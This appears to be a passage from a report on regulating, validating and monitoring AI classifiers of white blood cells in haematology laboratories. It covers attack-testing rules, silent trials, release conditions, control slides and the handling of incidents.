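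In 2005, a consensus group of the International Society for Laboratory Hematology published 41 rules for deciding which samples need a smear, based on the blood analyser's counts and flags. In a trial on 13,298 samples, the rules sent 18.6% for a review that found nothing and missed another 2.9% that had an abnormal smear. Laboratories often accept up to 5% for such misses, but the 2.9% is a share of all samples. Only about 14% of samples had an abnormal smear, so the rules missed about a fifth of those, though many of the abnormalities were probably minor. A laboratory that adopts the rules should check them against its own samples and count missed blasts separately.

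The ICSH reviewed digital morphology analysers in 2019 and concluded that a skilled morphologist was still essential for reclassifying cells and interpreting the smear. It called for common standards for staining, magnification and colour, and for better recognition of abnormal cells. These are recommendations, but they address the faults a laboratory is most likely to meet.

### What would count as evidence

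| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence for a white-cell classifier | Minimum robustness figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cell-locating device rule | Binding | Comparison of operator-reviewed results with an earlier device or a microscope | None |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software | Draft, not binding | Recall by cell type on new patients and sites; an assessment of crafted inputs | None |
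| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final; an authorised plan binds the manufacturer | Test slides and pass marks fixed before retraining | The manufacturer proposes its own |
| US device security statute and guidance | Statute binding; guidance final but not binding | A threat model that includes altered pictures, penetration tests, file checks | None |
| IVDR | Binding | Performance by cell type, repeatability, access controls | None |
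| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to new or significantly changed diagnostics from 2 August 2028 | Degradation tests and adapted attacks, or a documented case that attack measures are not appropriate | None |
| CLIA verification | Binding on US laboratories | Local comparison with manual counts, repeat scans | None |
| ISO 15189 | Voluntary unless an accreditor or national law requires it | Local verification records, or full validation of an in-house classifier | None |
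| Smear-review and ICSH recommendations | Not binding | A local audit of missed abnormal smears; records of expert review | None for image changes |

### Whether attack testing should be compulsory

The best argument for a legal duty to test and disclose is that laboratories cannot run the full test themselves because they lack the classifier's parameters. Without this duty, a buyer may never learn how the classifier behaves under attack. The BloodMNIST results showed that tests for ordinary faults are no substitute for testing under attack.

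The European Union makes a similar argument in the Omnibus, which lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks that the AI Act covers in addition to existing product law. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry association MedTech Europe objects to keeping two overlapping sets of rules. It wants the notified bodies that already assess devices to handle the AI-specific duties under the device laws, and does not ask for those duties to be removed. The dispute is therefore mostly about who checks and under which law, and a duty to test could remain either way.

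One argument against requiring adversarial testing is that bad stains and dirty lenses are far more common than attacks. A notified body's experts have limited hours, and time spent on perturbations leaves less for checking whether the blasts in the test set came from more than one hospital. Testing with a weak attack could also make a classifier seem more robust than it is.

Computing time is a poor reason to object to the test. Attacking all 902 blasts in the WBCBench test set with the full AutoAttack would take as much computation as classifying about 10 million pictures, if each gradient step takes as much as classifying three. At 1,000 pictures a second, that is under three hours. The test also reuses pictures that the manufacturer already needs for its other tests. The worry about diverted effort is most justified for adapting the attack to the classifier's defences, which takes much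 more skilled labour than running AutoAttack.

Requiring manufacturers to reach a minimum robustness score would be riskier than only requiring them to test robustness. To reach the score, a manufacturer might use adversarial training and lose accuracy on clean images, perhaps most of all on rare cells. Suppose recall for blasts fell from 0.87 to 0.80. If errors are independent, the chance that a 200-cell count reports no blasts in a patient with 1% blasts would rise from 17% to 20%. More patients would get a falsely reassuring count in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen.

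Requiring manufacturers to run the attacks and publish the results, without setting a pass mark, would avoid most of this harm and let buyers compare products. These tests should supplement tests on degraded images and on slides from other laboratories, which should come first. Article 15 could have roughly this effect, since it sets no threshold and the instructions must state the robustness that the manufacturer tested. Much depends on how strictly notified bodies interpret "where appropriate". They could reasonably demand more from software that classifies images sent over a hospital network than from a closed analyser where an operator reviews every label.

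## Deciding on deployment and monitoring afterwards

After testing a classifier, a laboratory still has to decide how to use it. A miss rate that would be unacceptable in software that reports results by itself may be tolerable in software that only sets the order in which a technician reads smears.

### Four roles

| Role | Errors that reach the patient | Evidence to demand first |
|---|---|---|
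| Research only | None, as long as nobody treating the patient sees the output | Ethical approval where required, secure handling of pictures |
| Ordering the worklist | Delays, when a smear with blasts goes to the bottom of the list | Recall by smear on local samples, the longest wait at the bottom of the list |
| Proposing classes that a person confirms | Wrong labels that the person accepts, cells the camera never photographed | Tests on clean, degraded and outside pictures, a trial on live samples, a measurement of how many wrong labels reviewers catch |
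| Reporting without review | Every wrong label that changes the result | All of the above, an adapted attack test, a large prospective comparison with expert reading, proof that faults come to light within hours |

A classifier that orders the worklist can be fairly imprecise and still help, because staff still read every smear. Dasdelen and colleagues' model identified 99% of test patients with a blood cancer, with a specificity of 88%. If it performed as well in a laboratory that reads 400 smears a day, two of them with blasts, it would move about 50 smears to the top of the list, usually including both with blasts.

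The model would probably do worse in practice. The patients came from a specialist leukaemia laboratory, and the model correctly labelled only 45% of those with reactive changes, which are common in a general hospital. It also assigned 9 of 37 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia to myelodysplastic syndrome, usually a slower disease, and these 9 had fewer blasts than the others. A laboratory should therefore sort smears by the overall probability of cancer rather than the probability of acute leukaemia. It should also check how carefully staff read the smears at the bottom of the list. If they expect those smears to be normal and hurry through them, they could miss a cancer that would otherwise only have been diagnosed late.

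It may matter whether the reviewer examines the images before or after seeing the software's proposed classes. A trial sponsored by Harvard Medical School, listed in Power's *AI-Assisted Review for Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia*, compares doctors reading bone marrow samples alone, with AI as a double-check, and with AI as the first reader.

### One laboratory, worked through

Every input in this example is assumed.

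| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Smears | 100,000 a year, or 400 on each of 250 working days |
| Smears with blasts | 500 a year, or 2 a day |
| Blast smears on which the classifier finds no blasts | 2% |
| Share of those misses that reviewers catch | 80% |
| Bad days, when a fault hides blasts from the software and the reviewer | 1 a year |

The classifier misses 10 of the 500 cases, reviewers catch 8, and 2 patients get a falsely reassuring report. On average, another 2 blast cases arrive on the bad day. If the laboratory misses both, that day causes as much harm as the rest of the year.

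For a miss rate m, a share c of misses caught by reviewers, and a fault that lasts d days, the expected number of missed patients is

500 · m · (1 − c) + 2 · d.

| Change from the example | Routine misses | Misses during the fault | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Classifier misses 1% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Classifier misses 5% | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Reviewers catch 95% | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
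| Reviewers catch 50% | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| No review | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Staff notice the fault after a quarter of a day | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Staff notice the fault after five days | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Taking five days to notice the fault does as much harm as abolishing review. Noticing it within six hours saves one and a half patients a year, while halving the classifier's miss rate saves one. A laboratory with these figures should spend money on catching faults before spending it on a slightly better classifier.

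The example assumes that the fault also prevents the reviewer from finding the blasts. Blur that hides the chromatin could do this, and so could a camera that skips the part of the film where the blasts lie. If the fault changes only the labels and reviewers still catch 80% of misses, an average of 0.4 patients would be missed on a bad day. However, reviewers may not maintain that rate when they suddenly face many more wrong labels than usual.

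Review also takes about 3,300 hours a year, assuming two minutes a smear, and prevents 8 missed cases, or roughly 400 hours for each. With a miss rate of 0.2%, the same work would prevent only 0.8 of a case, and reporting without review would start to look reasonable. But reviewers are often the first to notice a staining fault. If dropping review let a fault go unnoticed for even one extra day, the two additional missed patients would outweigh the time saved.

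### Comparison with human reading

Without the classifier, a person would read the smears at a microscope, and people also miss blasts. In the example, the classifier with review misses 4 of 500 cases, or 0.8%. If the laboratory's staff miss 2% when they read smears unaided, using the classifier with review catches 6 more cases a year, but if they miss 0.5%, it misses one or two more. A laboratory can estimate its staff's miss rate by having a second expert reread a sample of old smears, concentrating on patients who later turned out to have leukaemia.

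Human readers vary widely in published comparisons. The 15 morphologists tested by Xu and colleagues were between 84.8% and 97.6% accurate. The MC-100i, which came second overall, beat only 10 of the 15 on abnormal cells. But the test used single cells, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts normally use the rest of the smear to interpret a difficult one. The test therefore probably understated how well the morphologists would do at a microscope. Observers disagree about blast counts in bone marrow as well as in blood, according to *Putting the I in AML*.

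Human errors are also less likely to happen all at once, because a tired technician affects only the smears she reads, while a faulty update affects every smear the software classifies. A bad stain can cause errors by both people and software.

Delay also matters, although the evidence that analysers save time is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which the DI-60 took longer per cell than manual counting in samples with low white cell counts. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted early screening of acute promyelocytic leukaemia in blood smears*, a technologist with three years' experience worked faster with the MC-100i than an expert did with a microscope. However, according to the paper's description of the timing, the instrument classified 100 cells and the person counted 200, so part of the gain may come from counting fewer cells.

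### Where nobody can read the smear

Dasdelen and colleagues describe a serious shortage of trained readers in low-resource countries. In hospitals with no expert, the choice may be between an imperfect classifier and no reading at all.

In the MC-100i study, the instrument flagged every patient with APL and only two others, which supports using it in such places. Those two had another blood cancer, so the false alarm would still have sent them to a specialist. If 10 of 1,000 patients with bleeding symptoms had APL, then at the study's rates the instrument would find all 10 and raise about 14 false alarms. Most of the alarms would be wrong, but this might be acceptable, since a false alarm for APL does far less harm than a missed case.

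However, these results depended on conditions that such a hospital may lack. A machine made and stained every smear in the study and passed it to the analyser automatically. Kim and colleagues note that hand-made smears are generally less consistent, and a hospital without an expert may have no slide-making machine either. It may also have nobody who would notice a fault, so errors could continue for weeks. An alarm can save a life only if the hospital has ATRA and platelets or can transfer the patient quickly.

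An untrained reviewer is a weak safeguard against a classifier's errors. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices studied examples and then judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, as half of the images did. The novices were right about 70% of the time and a neural network about 94%. If their errors were independent, the network would be right in 87% of disagreements, so a novice who overruled it would usually replace a correct label with a wrong one. The novices were also far too confident. Practice with the network's predictions improved the calibration of their later, unaided judgements when they saw its original, underconfident probabilities, but not when they saw probabilities matched to its accuracy.

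Using the classifier only to raise alarms would resolve much of the disagreement. If it detects abnormal promyelocytes, the hospital calls a specialist and starts emergency treatment. If it finds nothing, the hospital states in the report that no expert has read the smear, and the doctor acts on the symptoms as before. If a fault hides blasts, the patient then loses the benefit of the classifier, but the doctor is not falsely reassured, provided doctors do not start treating the absence of an alarm as a normal result.

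A hospital with a reliable connection can do better by sending the pictures to an expert elsewhere. Kim and colleagues reported that one laboratory cut its turnaround time by 15.8% over five months after introducing remote review with Scopio's X100, though the analysis covered only weekends and the first two weekdays. Sending pictures away makes tampering easier, so the hospital should store a hash of each one.

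Routine blood results could provide another check that needs no smear. In *International testing and refinement of AI algorithms predicting acute leukemia subtypes* (2026), Turki and colleagues used data from 6,206 patients at 20 centres to test a tool that predicts the type of acute leukaemia from these results. Excluding 12.1% of patients raised the AUROC for acute myeloid leukaemia from 0.72 to 0.84. All the patients had leukaemia, so the study does not show how well the tool would distinguish them from other patients.

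### Running the classifier silently first

In a silent trial, a fixed version of the software classifies live samples, but the staff treating the patients cannot see its answers. The trial tests the software on the laboratory's own stain and patients without putting anyone at risk. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the lack of such local evidence as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI.

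*STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. To the STEP team's knowledge, only one of these, the team's own, tested a model for tissue slides with the standard pathology stain. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review team wants silent trials to become mandatory. It found no formal guidelines for running them, and some trials had used measures with no clinical value.

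The trial has to include enough blast cases. If the classifier finds blasts on every smear that contains them, the laboratory needs at least 149 such smears to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 2%, because 0.98^n first falls below 0.05 at n = 149. The example laboratory would collect these in just under four months, but one with 50 blast cases a year would need three years. A classifier that truly misses 0.5% of cases would fail this test more than half the time, because a single miss is enough to fail. Allowing up to two misses in about 315 smears gives the same confidence, and this classifier would pass nearly 80% of the time.

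Evaluations are usually much smaller. Kim and colleagues describe a guideline that recommends at least 200 samples, with 5 to 10 cases of each abnormality. Detecting all of ten leukaemia cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. The MC-100i detected 46 out of 46, which is still compatible with a miss rate of about 6%.

An expert should settle each disagreement between the software and the routine reading. The laboratory should later check for leukaemia in patients whom both had passed as normal. A silent trial cannot measure how well reviewers catch wrong labels, because they do not see the labels the software proposes. To measure this, the laboratory can add old smears with labels known to be wrong to the reviewers' work, marked so that no result reaches a patient's record. Measuring a catch rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 such cases.

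The trial should come with degradation tests. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires "stress-testing with adversarial inputs" before a system goes into use, but its examples, severe metal artefacts and unusual anatomy, are faults and unfamiliar cases rather than computed perturbations. A supplier could therefore pass such a test without running PGD.

### Accounts of real use

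Published accounts of blood-cell AI in routine work mostly describe software that proposes a classification for a person to confirm. The longest, *Development of Machine‐Assisted, Human‐Centred Bone Marrow Cell Classification*, covers three and a half years. Staff adapted a blood analyser to photograph marrow cells and confirmed the classes on a large screen. They classified 657 of 683 samples this way, and the blast percentages were comparable to those from a microscope. This shows that a laboratory can keep such a system running for years, although a person always made the final classification.

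*Assessment of the Performance of Siemens Scopio Digital Morphology* tested another system on marrow samples in a large hospital laboratory. The software's proposed labels were reasonable for the main cell families but more variable for blasts and lymphoid cells. People who reclassified the cells on screen could reliably recognise the features of APL. The images in both studies were good enough for diagnosis, but the second gives little support for trusting the software's labels for blasts.

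Manufacturers stress the time saved. Scopio Labs' *From Microscope to Mouse Click* reports that hands-on review of 225 slides fell from 9 hours 19 minutes to 1 hour 19 minutes in a study at TriCore Reference Laboratory in New Mexico between January and May 2026. The company also gives an average of about 2.5 minutes per flagged case. At that rate, 79 minutes covers only about 32 slides, so most of the saving may come from spending almost no time on slides the software did not flag. If so, safety depends on how often the software fails to flag a slide with blasts, which a study of working time does not measure.

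*Molecular Pathology, Artificial Intelligence, and New Technologies in Hematologic Diagnostics* cites an evaluation suggesting that CellaVision's DM96 could safely reduce manual smear review in routine cases. But strong evidence that AI medical devices improve patients' health is rare. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness.

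### Written release conditions

A laboratory should write down its conditions for deployment before it sees the final test results, so that nobody can lower them to suit the product. The most important is a minimum recall for blasts and promyelocytes, but the usual definition of recall is too strict. It counts a promyelocyte labelled as a myelocyte as missed, although that label still prompts a closer look. Even the best entries to WBCBench did poorly on promyelocytes, so requiring 90% recall under this definition would probably exclude every current classifier.

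The laboratory can instead count how many of these cells receive any "alarm class", meaning blast, promyelocyte, abnormal promyelocyte, myelocyte or metamyelocyte. By this measure, recall in the MC-100i study rises from 62.8% to 89.4% for abnormal promyelocytes and from 94.9% to 97.8% for blasts.

The next table gives illustrative minimums for the example laboratory, using the severity levels that Tian and colleagues defined for WBCBench. The minimums apply to the lower end of the 95% margin of error, calculated by resampling patients.

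| Picture quality | Blasts given an alarm class | Promyelocytes, normal or abnormal, given an alarm class |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 85% |
| Mild degradation | 93% | 83% |
| Moderate degradation | 85%, counting abstentions as found | 75%, counting abstentions as found |
| Extreme degradation | The software rejects at least 95% of pictures | The software rejects at least 95% of pictures |

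The remaining conditions set out how staff may use the software.

| Condition | Wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | The software proposes classes. A trained operator looks at every picture before releasing a result. |
| Missed smears | The silent trial shows, with 95% confidence, that the software misses blasts on fewer than 2% of smears that contain them. |
| Excluded samples | An expert also reads the glass slide if the white cell count is below 2.0 × 10⁹ per litre, the analyser flags blasts, or the patient is receiving treatment for APL. |
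| Security | The software accepts pictures only from its own camera. Any other arrangement requires stored hashes and an attack test at 4/255. |
| Fallback | Every shift includes people who can read smears at a microscope and have done so within the past month. |
| Right to stop | Any operator may stop the software without asking a manager. Only the laboratory director may restart it. |
| Expiry | Permission ends after 12 months, or at once if the stain, scanner or software changes. |

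The excluded samples are of kinds that instruments are known to handle poorly, such as the low-count samples in which Wang and colleagues found that instruments often missed blasts. Xu and colleagues found that the MC-100i detected only 79.7% of abnormal promyelocytes in patients already receiving treatment. Manufacturers may object to such limits. Bengtsson (2020), in *Digital morphology analyzers in hematology*, wrote on behalf of CellaVision that the ICSH's review had misunderstood some earlier studies and could discourage laboratories from using the technology. A laboratory can remove an exclusion once its own results justify doing so.

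The fallback works only if there are enough staff to carry it out. If each smear takes five minutes, reading 400 by microscope takes about 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in a working day. The laboratory should decide in advance which samples to read first, such as those with analyser flags, low platelets or no previous diagnosis, and which hospital could take the rest.

### Monitoring after release

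Laboratories get little outside help with monitoring. Kim and colleagues report that neither the College of American Pathologists nor national schemes offer a standard external quality check for digital morphology analysers. They also cite a French survey in which many laboratories did not run regular quality controls. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, describes research on monitoring medical AI after release as inconsistent in methods and concepts.

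The simplest check is for staff to scan the same control slide every morning and compare the result with earlier ones. When the MC-100i scanned slides repeatedly, the blast percentage typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. On a control slide with 22% blasts, a reading below about 17.5% would be more than three standard deviations low and a good reason to stop. Each laboratory should measure this variation on its own slides.

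A stored slide tests the lamp, camera and software, but not that day's stain. The laboratory also needs a fresh control, made and stained that morning from a leftover sample, ideally one with blasts. With one control each morning, a fault that starts at a random moment affects an average of 200 smears before the next control. Adding a second control at midday reduces the average to 100.

Between controls, the software can track the average share of each cell type. Suppose monocytes average 6% of cells, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between patients. The average of 50 smears, about an hour's work, has a standard error of 3/√50, or 0.42 points. A stain fault that raised the average to 8% would stand out within the hour.

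Tracking averages can reveal faults that affect common cells, but it is unlikely to reveal the most dangerous error, which is missing blasts. Two smears with 20% blasts contribute 80 blasts to the day's 80,000 cells. If the software labelled them all as monocytes, the monocyte share would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, less than it normally varies from day to day. Detecting a fault or an attack that affects only blasts requires controls that contain blasts.

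Abstentions and operators' corrections are also worth charting. A sudden rise in abstentions suggests blurred images or poor staining. A fall in corrections could mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking closely. The planted smears described earlier can distinguish between these two explanations.

Counting missed patients is too slow to serve as the main check. The example laboratory expects two routine misses a year. If the true rate doubled to four, the laboratory would still have about a one in four chance of seeing two or fewer in a year.

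After a planned change, the laboratory should test everything that the change could have affected.

| Change | Material for the retest |
|---|---|
| Software version | Stored pictures with known labels, then the control slides |
| Scanner, lamp or camera | Stored glass slides, scanned before and after |
| Stain or slide-making machine | New smears from the same tubes, prepared the old way and the new way |

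The retest has to include rare cells. Kim and colleagues describe a comparison of three staining methods on one analyser. The results agreed closely for neutrophils and lymphocytes but varied for other white cells. A retest on healthy blood could easily have missed this variation.

### Stopping, rolling back and reporting

When a control fails, staff stop the software, switch to manual reading and look for the cause. If the fault appeared after an update, they can restore the previous version, provided they kept it and the manufacturer allows it. They should first check whether the update also fixed a security flaw. Restoring the previous version will not help if the cause is the stain or the lens.

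The laboratory must then check the reports it has already sent out, because every smear since the last successful control is suspect. If the control passed on Monday morning and failed on Tuesday morning, that is 400 smears, with two blast cases expected among them. Staff should reread the glass slides, not the stored pictures, in case the camera was at fault, and should telephone the doctor as soon as they find a missed blast. If the stain was at fault, they need new smears from the original tubes, or fresh blood if the samples are too old.

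For each incident, the laboratory should keep the original image and its hash, the software version, the stain batch, the class probabilities, the operator's action and what happened to the patient. Without the original file, nobody could tell an ordinary error from a tampered image. The laboratory should send the record to the manufacturer and, where the law requires it, to the regulator.

Near misses belong in the same log. If an operator moves a blast out of the lymphocyte group, the patient is not harmed, but the correction may be the first sign of a fault. In the example, operators catch four such errors for every one that reaches a patient, so a laboratory that records these catches will see a problem sooner. A manufacturer that receives reports from many laboratories could also spot a pattern too rare for any one of them to notice.
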